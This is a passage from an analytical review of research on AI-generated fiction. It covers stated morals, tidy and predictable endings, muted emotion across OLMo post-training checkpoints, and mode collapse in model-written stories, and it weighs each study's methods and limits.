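Other recent papers support some of these findings with different measures. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found one basic plot structure in stories by the smaller OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes overly fast pacing in model-written stories, which is consistent with GPT-4's early climaxes. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the endings of stories by leading models are much easier to guess than those of *New Yorker* fiction. Its measure doesn't show whether the endings are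 happy, since sad endings can be just as easy to guess.

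## Stated morals and predictable endings in recent AI fiction

An ending can be happy, tidy or predictable, and a reader who finds AI fiction bland may be reacting to any of these. Suppose Ruth finds the boat empty, learns that her brother drowned, burns her letters and goes home at peace. That ending is tidy because it answers the questions the opening raised, but few people would call it happy. If Ruth instead embraces her brother on the quay as two policemen approach, the ending is happy for the moment but not tidy. Either ending is predictable if the earlier pages let a reader guess it.

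Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how AI stories resolve their plots. All the AI stories came from tuned models, with no base model for comparison, so the studies cannot show what post-training changed.

### Stated morals and single-track plots

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compares short stories by human authors with AI stories built on the same premises. The 10,272 human stories came from anthologies in Books3, a large collection of published books. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each one into a writing prompt of up to 120 words, and five models then wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Apart from 24 refusals, this gave six versions of each premise, or 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

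Labelling so many stories by hand was impractical, so the researchers used models for the analysis too. For a separate set of 100 premises, GPT-5.1 summarised all six versions in a standard outline, with headings such as characters, events and setting, then compared the outlines with their sources hidden. The outlines steered the comparison towards plot. In an early trial without them, the differences were mostly stylistic. GPT-5.1 then proposed multiple-choice questions that might distinguish the six sources, such as how explicitly a story states its morals. Merging near-duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story.

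Gemini's answers were consistent over five runs, with an agreement score of 0.90 out of 1. Two people also answered 240 of the questions about 12 stories. Gemini's average kappa with them was 0.84, higher than the 0.74 between the two people. This is reassuring, but 12 stories is a small sample for a corpus of this size.

A classifier that used only the answers about narrative, not style, scored 93 out of 100 at separating human from AI stories. Russell and colleagues then identified 30 core features on which the five models differed consistently from the human authors. The table lists the ones most relevant to morals and endings, with the AI figures averaged over the five models.

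| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| How explicitly the story states its themes or morals (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves as philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

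AI stories score about 20 per cent higher than human stories for explicit morals, a gap of about a sixth of the scale's full range. About half of the narrators in human fiction also state a theme.

An AI version of Ruth's story with all these features would follow only Ruth and leave out the subplot about the harbour master's debts. Her decision to forgive her brother would resolve the story, whatever was in the boat. The narrator would then explain what forgiveness had taught her. In the human stories, outside events contribute more to the resolution, and more protagonists do things that the reader is left to judge.

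The writing prompts may account for some of the gap. Russell and colleagues told Gemini to convey each story's essence, theme and style. One resulting prompt, about a bone specialist helping the police, includes the detail that the case will permanently change how she sees the living and the dead. A model may state the theme because it was in the instructions. The human author had no such instruction. A short prompt can hardly mention every subplot either.

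Length also matters, because stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words, about half the human average of 6,400, which leaves less room for a second plot. But length cannot fully explain the pattern, since all five models show the core features, and Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote slightly longer stories than the human writers did.

These habits also remain after editing. The researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwrought prose and needless explanation, following examples by professional writers. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. Editing can therefore make AI prose less obvious without changing how the plot works.

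### Tidy endings in bleak places

*StoryScope* shows that AI stories have tidier plots and plainer morals than human stories, but not that their endings are happier. None of its 30 core features measures whether a story ends happily. If any of its 304 questions covered this, the answers did not differ strongly and consistently enough between AI and human stories to yield a core feature.

The differences between the five models are another reason to keep the two claims apart. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings, with long wrap-ups after the climax, but also the bleakest settings, 88 per cent of which were labelled bleak and oppressive. Events escalated less in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories than in those from any other source, and the stories tended to have quiet endings and epilogues. GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous. These differences are lost in a single figure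 for "AI fiction", and a developer could plausibly make a model's endings sadder without making them less tidy.

Happy endings are much more prominent in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), by Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers of the University of Bergen. In January 2025 they gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", varying the nationality to cover 236 countries and territories. They collected 50 stories for each, 11,800 in all, and 50 more with no nationality in the prompt. They included the word "potential" because in earlier tests the model had often summarised existing novels instead of inventing a story.

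One plot dominates the collection. In the typical American version, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. She hears that a developer wants to pull down the old buildings, or that the townspeople have lost touch with their history. She organises a community event, the town recovers its spirit, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, a girl returns to her village, meets forest spirits who warn her of a threat, and rallies the community. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances until the protagonist holds a festival. Some Indian protagonists leave their village for an education, but many of them return.

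Most of these conflicts are minor, romance is almost absent, and the protagonist usually succeeds by returning to tradition. Even in the Palestinian stories, where the conflict is clearly serious, the characters respond by standing firm with their community. Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence of happy endings, though the hero only restores what was there before, and nobody wins a fortune or marries a stranger.

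The evidence that the plot is so common rests mainly on close reading. Rettberg and Wigers concentrated on the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled many others rather than reading them all. They found that after about ten stories from one country, the rest repeated the same material. They also used an automatic emotion classifier, but it could not handle texts of this length, so they ran it on 50-word summaries by gpt-4o-mini. The classifier was trained on single sentences from Twitter and had no neutral category, so it is a poor guide to how a story ends.

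Rettberg and Wigers's collection contains no stories by people, so it shows how alike gpt-4o-mini's stories are but not how far they differ from human ones. They point out that Hallmark films were telling very similar stories long before language models did, and gpt-4o-mini might look quite ordinary beside those films. The prompt also encourages the similarity, since a request for a "Norwegian story" invites a writer to focus on Norway's heritage. A request for a story about a debt or a burglary might not produce one with a festival in it.

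They suspect two causes. The model may have learned the plot from its training data, which a later section discusses, and reinforcement learning may have steered it away from subjects such as extremism and self-harm that are central to many novels. However, their account of that training wrongly places gpt-4o-mini in OpenAI's o-series, a line of models trained to reason step by step. It is a small version of GPT-4o, not a reasoning model.

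### A hundred guesses at the ending

The recurring plot makes gpt-4o-mini's stories resemble one another. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui and colleagues instead studied how easily a reader partway through a story could guess its ending. Their measure, 100-Endings, uses one language model to guess and another to grade the guesses.

At nearly every sentence boundary between 10 and 99 per cent of the way through a story, the researchers give the text so far to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and ask it to describe how the story ends. They ask 100 times, using a setting that varies the answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then compares each forecast with the actual rest of the story and answers yes or no on whether they match. The no-rate is the share of forecasts that get a no. If 80 of the 100 forecasts for Ruth's story predict a reunion, and one happens, the no-rate at that point is 0.20. The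 story's score is the average no-rate across all the points, so a higher score means a less predictable story.

Sui and colleagues are unclear about what counts as a "match". Their main text describes a strict standard, under which events must overlap and a vague similarity of theme is not enough. The prompt they print for the judge model is much looser. Under that prompt, a forecast matches if it has similar characters, similar types of event or a matching emotional arc, and fails only if the outcome is fundamentally different. A forecast of a warm ending could then count as correct for almost any warm ending.

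The researchers scored fiction from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories that ten leading models wrote for a creative-writing benchmark. The last column covers only points where a reader has seen at least 80 per cent of the story.

| Stories | Number | No-rate, whole story | No-rate, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, from guided writing sessions) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
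| StoryStar (amateur, unedited) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

In the last fifth of a story, about 78 per cent of the forecasts were right for the models' stories and 39 per cent for the magazine's. If the scored points are spread evenly, the last fifth accounts for about three-fifths of the overall gap. Before that, the AI stories were only a little easier to guess than the professional ones. The magazine's writers also kept questions open for longer. After a moment that made the ending harder to guess, their stories kept 52 per cent of the peak no-rate over the next ten scored points, compared with 23 per cent for the models' stories. This fits the early climaxes that Tian and colleagues found in GPT-4's plots.

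The *New Yorker* stories were about two and a half times as long as the models', which could have made their endings harder to guess. To check this, the researchers sorted all the stories into four groups by length. The magazine had the highest no-rate in the last fifth in all four groups, and the models had the lowest in three. Genre made little difference among the magazine's stories.

A check against human readers gave weaker support. Three humanities scholars judged 600 forecasts for six AI stories, with two scholars to each forecast, and the pairs agreed 70.5 per cent of the time. On the forecasts where they agreed, the judge model gave the same answer 68.3 per cent of the time. It erred mostly by accepting wrong forecasts, perhaps because its instructions were looser. It was least reliable late in the stories, where the scholars agreed most often and where the table shows the largest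 gap. The check included no human fiction, so it cannot show whether the judge model makes the same mistakes on magazine stories.

The result is also harder to interpret because the forecaster is itself a tuned model. Suppose human writers reunite Ruth with her brother half the time, but Qwen3-32B predicts a reunion in 80 of its 100 forecasts. A story that reunites them then gets a no-rate of 0.20, and one with an empty boat gets 0.80, although human writers choose the two endings equally often. If the ten leading models also lean towards reunions, their stories will look predictable partly because they share the forecaster's bias. Sui and colleagues did not use Qwen3 to write stories, which reduces circularity, but the other tuned models may still share its bias. Repeating the measurement with a base model as forecaster would show how much of the gap comes from this shared bias.

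100-Endings also doesn't test for mode collapse. If the wedding-party model switched from a story about an air crash to one about a wedding, almost every forecast made before the switch would be wrong, and the no-rate would be close to 1 until then. Comparing many samples with one another, as Gwern suggested, would reveal the repetition. The gpt-4o-mini stories are evidence of sameness across a collection, but *Spoiler Alert* shows only that AI stories are more predictable from their own earlier pages.

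A predictable story isn't necessarily a bad one. "The Fellow" by Joy Williams, a surreal *New Yorker* story in which a dog begins to speak, scored 0.403, well below the average for the models. It has little plot, so the forecasts were often right, but each small revelation briefly changed which ending seemed likely.

### Model judges and magazine fiction

Developers and researchers often use language models to grade creative writing because human readers are slow and expensive. Sui and colleagues tested this practice with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a widely used benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, including prose quality and emotional complexity. GPT-5.2 averaged 83.8 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 82.0. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 78.6, and the two amateur collections averaged 60.9 and 45.8. The judge distinguished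 professional from amateur writing, but it scored the AI stories higher than both.

Length does not explain the ranking. Model judges tend to favour longer texts, and most of the AI stories were shorter than the magazine's. When the researchers limited GPT-5.2 to 2,000 to 3,000 words, the range of the magazine stories in this test, it scored 84.3.

The criteria already cover some of the faults that readers complain about. One lowers a story's score if the ending is too positive for what came before, and another does so if the story is unsurprising. GPT-5.2 still averaged 83.9 on the eight criteria closest to tension, compared with 78.4 for the magazine. Telling a model judge to look for unearned happiness was evidently not enough to change the ranking.

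Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that a model's single attempt could surpass fiction that professionals revise for months and editors select. They cite earlier studies with human readers, but they did not ask readers to compare these stories. The ten leading models averaged 81.9, only about three points above the magazine, and one of the paper's estimates puts the margin of error for the magazine's score at more than four points. One of the 22 criteria is adherence to instructions, which could disadvantage writers who were not answering a benchmark's prompt. It is more certain that the judge gave professional fiction no advantage over AI stories whose endings were far easier to guess.

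This result could help explain positivity bias because a judge's score can also serve as a reward. If a developer tuned a model on scores like these, training would do little to discourage early resolution, even if no one at the company wanted predictable stories. But EQ-Bench is a benchmark, and the result does not show that any of the ten models was trained on such a judge's scores.

### Planning what to withhold

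Sui and colleagues then tried to make AI stories harder to predict. In their method, a model breaks a well-known short story into seven scenes and notes the technique that makes each one effective. The model adapts this list to a new idea, planning for each scene what to reveal, what to hold back and how to raise the stakes, and then writes the story.

On the benchmark's 32 prompts, the method raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average no-rate from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the magazine's 0.765. In the last fifth of the stories, the rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340, closing less than half of the gap to the magazine's 0.607. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also improved in the last fifth, to 0.296 and 0.443. EQ-Bench scores showed no statistically detectable change. Sonnet's stories were about as unpredictable when it planned them without first analyzing a well-known story, so most of the gain came from the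 plan and the writing guided by it.

One prompt asked for a story about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop, with a quiet, ambiguous ending. About two-thirds of the way through the version Sonnet wrote without the plan, the owner invites the actor into the back room for tea, where he admits some private fears and the two warm to each other. From then on the forecasts were mostly right. In the version written with the plan, the two part without mentioning their attraction, and the owner pauses over a mistake in her ledger before correcting it. The no-rate stayed above 0.85 until 85 per cent of the way through. Both versions end gently, without tragedy, so the plan affected how long the outcome stayed uncertain more than how happy it was.

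The improvement may be smaller than these scores suggest. In the check with human readers, Sui and colleagues estimated what the no-rates would have been if people had marked the forecasts. They estimated 0.58 for the planned stories and 0.67 for the unplanned ones, which would make the planned stories easier to guess. The judge model had scored the planned stories slightly higher, at 0.69 to 0.67. Because the check covered only six stories, the researchers treat the reversal only as a caution. Readers rated one planned story the most tense of the six, but four of the five readers ranked another planned story last.

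## OLMo continuing the same stories after each stage of tuning

The studies of film plots, stated morals and predictable endings did not include a base model. Li and colleagues included one when they had four versions of OLMo continue the same stories and compared each continuation with the human author's. The versions share an architecture, size and pre-training text, so most of the differences between their continuations must come from post-training or from the different prompts that the base and tuned versions received.

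### Four checkpoints and 3,353 stories

The largest source was *The New Yorker*, with 3,023 stories of under 5,000 words from 1945 to 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, whose 28 writers worked from prompts over several weeks. They revised their stories after feedback from one another and needed a workshop leader's final approval. The remaining 100 came from StoryStar.

The researchers cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from every cut, about 268,000 in all. A typical *New Yorker* story in the set has about 2,700 words, so the 90 per cent cut leaves about 270 words to write, little more than the ending.

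The four versions are checkpoints, or copies that OLMo's developers saved along the way. The step from the base model to the SFT checkpoint includes more than one round of fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT round from a checkpoint that they had already fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning, because doing so improved benchmark scores. The preference pairs for DPO came from models rather than readers, so they are only indirectly linked to what people enjoy reading. In many pairs, the answer labeled better is the one a large model wrote, and the answer labeled worse is the one a small model wrote.

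The tuned versions received a chat message with instructions to continue the story "to its conclusion" in about as many words as the human author had used, keeping the same tone, style and voice. The base model received no instruction.

### Topic jumps, emotions and style

To measure how a story moves between topics, the researchers used an OpenAI model that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between one sentence's list and the next is the size of the topic jump. For each continuation they computed

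unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

If Ruth reads her brother's letters for three sentences and the next sentence is "By spring she had sold the boat," the story makes two small jumps and then a large one, which gives it an uneven rhythm. If she instead folds the letters, climbs the ladder and walks home along the quay, the jumps are all about the same size and the story scores lower.

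To measure emotion, they used a classifier that assigns one of 28 emotions to each sentence, then grouped the emotions. Their conflict group contains anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, which is narrower than what a novelist means by conflict. A storm that threatens the brother's boat is a conflict in the plot, but a sentence about Ruth's dread of it would count as fear.

The classifier was originally trained on Reddit comments, so the researchers retrained it on literary prose labelled by GPT-5.5. Three people checked 1,000 of GPT-5.5's labels and agreed with them fairly well (kappa = 0.68). The retrained classifier sorted 66 per cent of new sentences into the correct group out of four. It found only about half of the conflict sentences and about half of the surprise and curiosity sentences.

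To compare style, the researchers used a model designed to ignore what a sentence is about. They measured how much the style of each checkpoint's sentences differed from the human authors', and how much the average style varied from story to story.

### Less anger and more neutral prose

The table gives the average share of sentences in each emotion group for continuations of *New Yorker* stories.

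| Emotion group | Human authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
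| Other | 7.3% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

Conflict fell by 36 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and by 39 points in total by the final model. Surprise and curiosity fell most at DPO, which roughly halved their share. RLVR changed no group by more than two points.

The other measures changed in a similar order. Topic jumps were 8 per cent less uneven in size than the human authors' for the base model, 15 per cent for the SFT checkpoint and 22 per cent for the DPO and RLVR checkpoints. Smaller jumps don't explain the RLVR checkpoint's result, because its average jump was slightly larger than the human average.

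Much of the unevenness in the human continuations comes from the order of their sentences. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the human continuations' score fell from 0.104 to about 0.081, the same as the RLVR checkpoint's unshuffled score. Shuffling lowered the RLVR checkpoint's score by only 0.005.

Some of the printed examples illustrate the difference. In a story set in a pub, the human version jumps from an evening of singing straight to election day, while the RLVR checkpoint's version stays in the pub, where the drinkers plan a street dance. In a snorkelling story, the human version has the narrator float happily until a bell calls everyone to lunch. In the tuned model's version, a shadow crosses the sand and the suspense builds steadily. The model's version is both more even and more frightening, so an even rhythm does not imply a cheerful story.

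Style also became less varied. Compared with the human authors' stories, style varied about six times as much across the base model's stories, 0.84 times as much across the SFT checkpoint's and about half as much across the RLVR checkpoint's. Some of this narrowing is expected, since several thousand stories by many authors should vary more than one model's. The researchers therefore also compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening. Variation among the five fell to 83 per cent of the base model's level after SFT, 37 per cent after DPO and 43 per cent after RLVR.

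### How far to trust the base model as a yardstick

The base model had written more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, so much of the 39-point fall brought the model closer to human fiction.

Li and colleagues write that conflict, surprise and curiosity, and neutral prose were each further from the human level in the final model than in the base model. Their figures support this only for neutral prose, which went from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 points above it. Conflict went from 27 points above to 12 below, and surprise and curiosity from about 12 above to 8 below.

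The error matters because they use the overshoot to answer the objection that post-training does what a good editor does, cutting excess emotion and imposing a consistent voice. Their other reply is stronger because professional editors shaped the *New Yorker* stories, and the tuned model's prose differs most from those stories.

The excess of conflict also appears in only one of the three sources. In the other two, the base model's share of conflict was close to the human authors', at 12.2 against 11.2 per cent for Tell Me a Story and 9.7 against 9.9 per cent for StoryStar. If the emotionally charged web genres that Li and colleagues suspect were the whole explanation, the excess should appear when the model continues amateur stories too. Surprise and curiosity fit their suggestion better, since the base model wrote too much of both for all three sources.

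Some of the base model's *New Yorker* continuations may be bad text. They averaged 498 words but only about 12 sentences, or 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human writers and 15 for the RLVR checkpoint. Another count in the paper puts the base model at only 6 sentences. The program split the text wherever closing punctuation was followed by a space and then a capital letter or an opening quotation mark or bracket, so prose that lost its punctuation or capitals would come out as a few enormous sentences, each with a single emotion label. Labels for sentences that long are probably less reliable, and percentages based on about a dozen labels per continuation are rough.

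The sampling settings could have made this worse. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words, and at 1.0 its samples follow its own probabilities. Li and colleagues set it to 1.2 for every checkpoint, which makes unlikely words more common, although they also excluded the least likely ones. The base model's 47 per cent therefore only approximates its forecast of how *New Yorker* stories continue.

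Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) set the temperature differently in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a study of a smaller Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. They note that the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, but they use 0.6 for all checkpoints to keep the setting the same. On story prompts, their base model scored 0.23 for variety of wording and one of the models tuned from it scored 0.80, which suggests that the base model kept repeating phrases.

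Temperature also mattered in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). GPT-3.5 Turbo, run as a plain text completer, came close to human style at a temperature of 1 but ranked second to last among the models at a temperature of 0. Even so, a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human style overall. A base model can be a good basis for comparison if the settings suit it, and repeating the OLMo experiment at a temperature of 1.0 would show whether the excess of conflict remains.

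### The prompt and the weights

To test how much the difference in prompts mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction to continue the story, as plain text without the chat format. For *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79 to 69 per cent. The SFT checkpoint's share was 36.5 per cent, so the instruction accounts for about a quarter of the apparent effect of SFT. For the other two sources, the instruction changed the base model's share by less than two percentage points.

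The instruction affected style much more. With it, the base model's variation between *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times, and the SFT checkpoint's was 0.5. The 3.0 is lower than the six reported above because the researchers recalculated everything on matched stories. Almost all of the apparent narrowing between the base model and SFT could therefore come from the prompt, and the researchers advise caution about that comparison. Topic jumps hardly changed, and if anything became slightly more like the human authors'.

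The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints all received the same chat message, so comparisons between them avoid this problem and are the study's safest evidence that training, rather than prompting, changed the stories. The clearest effects in these comparisons are that surprise and curiosity fell by half at DPO and that continuations of the same opening became less varied.

Li and colleagues did not run the reverse control, in which the tuned checkpoints would continue a bare story with no instruction. It would show whether a tuned model writes muted prose whenever it continues a text, or mainly when the Assistant is answering a request. The instruction to finish the story in a set number of words could itself contribute to the effect.

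### Longer openings and the final tenth

If the tuned model's continuations were calm only because the prompt contained too little of the author's prose, a longer opening should make them less calm. The table gives the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in continuations of *New Yorker* stories from each cut point.

| Share of the story in the prompt | Human authors | Base | SFT | RLVR |
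|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.0% | 70.7% | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| 60% | 41.8% | 77.9% | 40.2% | 21.3% |
| 80% | 40.6% | 83.2% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| 90% | 39.5% | 84.9% | 29.2% | 19.5% |

The RLVR checkpoint remained about 20 points below the human authors at every cut, even though the model had seen more than twice as much of the story at 90 per cent as at 40 per cent. A later section uses this result to compare outcome steering with a changed expectation of who is writing.

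The SFT checkpoint behaved differently, with a share that almost matched the human authors' at the first cut but was 10 points below theirs at the last. A continuation from the last cut is nearly all ending, so the SFT model may write calmer endings than people do even though its middles are about as charged. The instruction's low word limit may also lead it to end the story quickly. DPO then lowered the share at every cut, and by much more at 40 per cent (to 22.6 per cent) than at 90 per cent (to 20.6 per cent).

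The base model's share instead rose as the stories approached their ends, while human authors' writing became slightly calmer. This is another sign that the base model is a poor guide to how people finish stories.

Post-training made topic jumps more even in long continuations but not in the last tenth of a story. When continuing from the 40 per cent point, the base model scored 0.106 for unevenness, almost the same as the human authors' 0.107, while the DPO and RLVR checkpoints scored about 0.08. From the 90 per cent point, the base model scored 0.075, slightly below the tuned checkpoints' 0.078 and well below the human authors' 0.100. The base model's few, long sentences could explain the result at 90 per cent, because a handful of jumps gives an unreliable measure of how much jumps vary.

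### Three kinds of story and one tone

Among the human authors, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was highest in *The New Yorker* and lowest in StoryStar, a spread of 17.8 points. For the RLVR checkpoint, the shares were 20.7 per cent for *The New Yorker*, 19.5 for Tell Me a Story and 17.3 for StoryStar, a spread of 3.3 points before rounding. The model was instructed to keep each story's tone, but its own tone varied little across the three sources.

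The base model's spread was about 46 points, so it exaggerated the contrast between the magazine and the amateur stories. The spread fell to about 12 points after SFT and to under 4 after DPO.

Differences in style between the sources shrank even more. On the study's measure of distance, the largest gap between two sources was 0.61 for the human authors and 0.01 for the RLVR checkpoint. The checkpoint's shared style across sources was close to that of the amateur writers. Its distance from the human authors was 0.018 for both Tell Me a Story and StoryStar, but 0.516 for *The New Yorker*. For Tell Me a Story, post-training moved the model's style closer to the human authors' style.

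If tested only on StoryStar, the RLVR checkpoint would seem to imitate the stories fairly faithfully, with the right style, about the right amount of neutral prose (38.8 per cent against 38.6) and slightly too little tension. Li and colleagues add that the magazine's house style differs from literary fiction in general, and that they tested no genre novels, screenplays or stories in other languages.

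### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The stage-by-stage evidence comes from a single model family. To see whether other models change in the same way, the researchers repeated the experiment with the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each cell in the table gives the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity for the human authors, the base model and the tuned model, in that order. The human figures vary because each family's comparison used its own matched set of stories.

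| Model family | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0 / 79.2 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 44.9 / 19.5 | 23.2 / 33.4 / 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 / 67.6 / 38.9 | 25.4 / 43.8 / 29.1 | 22.6 / 30.0 / 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 / 68.4 / 35.3 | 25.4 / 58.4 / 55.9 | 22.6 / 57.2 / 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 / 55.1 / 32.8 | 25.4 / 48.0 / 27.9 | 22.6 / 46.9 / 24.9 |

The tuned model wrote less conflict, surprise and curiosity than its base model in all nine new comparisons, which Li and colleagues report as support for their main finding. The margins of error overlap for two of Llama's three drops. The base models also exceeded the human level every time, so OLMo's base model is not unusual in this.

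Post-training mutes these models compared with their base versions, but only OLMo ended up far below the human authors. For *New Yorker* stories, the other three tuned models came within about two points of the human level. For the two amateur sources, all three ended above it, and Llama's tuned model had more than twice the human share.

The near-uniform tone across sources also looks specific to OLMo. Qwen's tuned model kept a spread of about 10 points and Gemma's about 8, with *The New Yorker* highest for both. Llama's tuned model reversed the order and wrote its calmest text for the magazine. The rhythm of topics differs from human writing more generally, with the tuned models' jumps more even than the human authors' in all nine comparisons. But Gemma's base model was already almost as even as its tuned version on two of the three sources, so tuning explains little of that gap.

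### Which stage, and why

Li and colleagues describe their evidence as geometric. It shows how far the text moved at each stage of tuning, but they did not examine the training data closely enough to identify the cause, or train altered versions of the model to test for it. They list several possible causes, including people's preference for conventional continuations and instruction data whose businesslike prose carries over into fiction.

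Karouzos and colleagues separately reached similar results with a different method. They generated 16 answers to every prompt with each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For prompts from a story-writing collection, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 7 distinct ones, while the final tuned model's amounted to fewer than 3. An AI judge still preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

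Over 15 kinds of task, most of them not fiction, SFT removed 38 per cent of the base model's variety, DPO removed a further 23 per cent of the original amount and the final reinforcement learning stage removed 5. A model that reasons before it answers, trained with the same recipe on other data, lost 62 per cent at SFT and only 4 at DPO. The same stage can therefore have very different effects on a model's output. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), which examined ten models and included a sequence of post-training checkpoints, found a stark difference in narrative diversity between people and models.

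The two OLMo teams agree that RLVR is not the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions in which the developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. These versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety on the story prompts, and the judge preferred them to the base model only half the time. Rewards for correct sums and working programs change stories little, as one would expect if no part of the reward concerns fiction.

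### Quieter stories, not happier ones

The emotion table does not show that post-training made the stories happier. The RLVR checkpoint wrote more sentences expressing sadness and loss than the human authors (10.9 per cent against 8.6) and more expressing fear and nervousness (10.3 against 8.0), but slightly fewer expressing warmth (5.6 against 6.4). After SFT, sadness and warmth each changed by at most about two percentage points.

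In the human authors' text, sentences of conflict, fear or sadness together outnumbered warm ones by about 5.7 to one. In the RLVR checkpoint's text, the ratio was about 5.2 to one. The balance was similar because both kinds of sentence were a little rarer than in the human text, with neutral sentences in their place. The tuned text is far less grim than the base model's, which had a ratio of about 34 to one, but that comparison relies on the base model's questionable *New Yorker* continuations.

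Li and colleagues argue that the classifier makes the same mistakes on human and model text, so its errors can only shrink the measured gaps. Correcting for its error rates doubled the gap between the RLVR checkpoint and the *New Yorker* authors from 20 to 41 points. The argument is reasonable for gaps between similar kinds of text, but the error rates come from human literary prose, and nobody has measured them on model text. If the classifier reads restrained sentences about anger as neutral more often when a tuned model wrote them, some of the gap is an artefact. Using the classifier's full set of probabilities instead of its top choice reduced the gap to 17 points.

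No readers judged the continuations, and Li and colleagues make no claim about the stories' quality. They call a study with readers the most important next step. Readers might not notice a 20-point difference in emotion labels, or might enjoy the calmer version.

None of the measures records whether a character gets what she wants. A classifier could label every sentence neutral or sad both when Ruth sits quietly in the cabin with her unopened letters and when two shy people reunite and say little. The researchers kept all the continuations, and those from the 90 per cent cut consist almost entirely of endings. Readers who did not know the source could mark each of these, and the human author's ending, as ending well or badly. That would test directly for happier endings at all four checkpoints, without any new training.

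## Fewer kinds of author, and the training data behind them

OLMo's tuned versions wrote in almost the same tone whether they were continuing a magazine story or an amateur one. Post-training may have narrowed the range of authors the model can imitate. One way to check is to describe different authors in the prompt, since a model that can still imitate many kinds of writer should write differently for each.

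### Asking a model to be somebody else

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models in this way. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, was fine-tuned only on example answers. OpenAI added RLHF for text-davinci-003, then further training in conversation for gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

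Each prompt gave the model a persona ("you are") or a person's style to copy ("write in the style of"). It could also specify that person's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, and whether the story was for one reader or several. It then asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory. Each model wrote one story for each of the 1,458 resulting prompts.

Literary theorists distinguish the person who wrote a text from the author a reader infers from it, whom they call the implied or virtual author. The virtual author is close to the implicit author that a predictive model infers. To find virtual authors in the stories, Hamilton sorted the stories into topics with a program called BERTopic and treated those with the same topic as having a similar virtual author.

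The program found many topics in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories, some as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". It found no coherent topic in most stories by the two older models, and the topics it did find consisted of common words such as "said" and "just". The program forms a topic only when several stories resemble one another, so Hamilton reads gpt-3.5-turbo's many topics as a sign of repetition. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also recurred in its stories whichever author the prompt described. Hamilton concludes that gpt-3.5-turbo suffers from mode collapse and is close to losing the ability to write as different authors.

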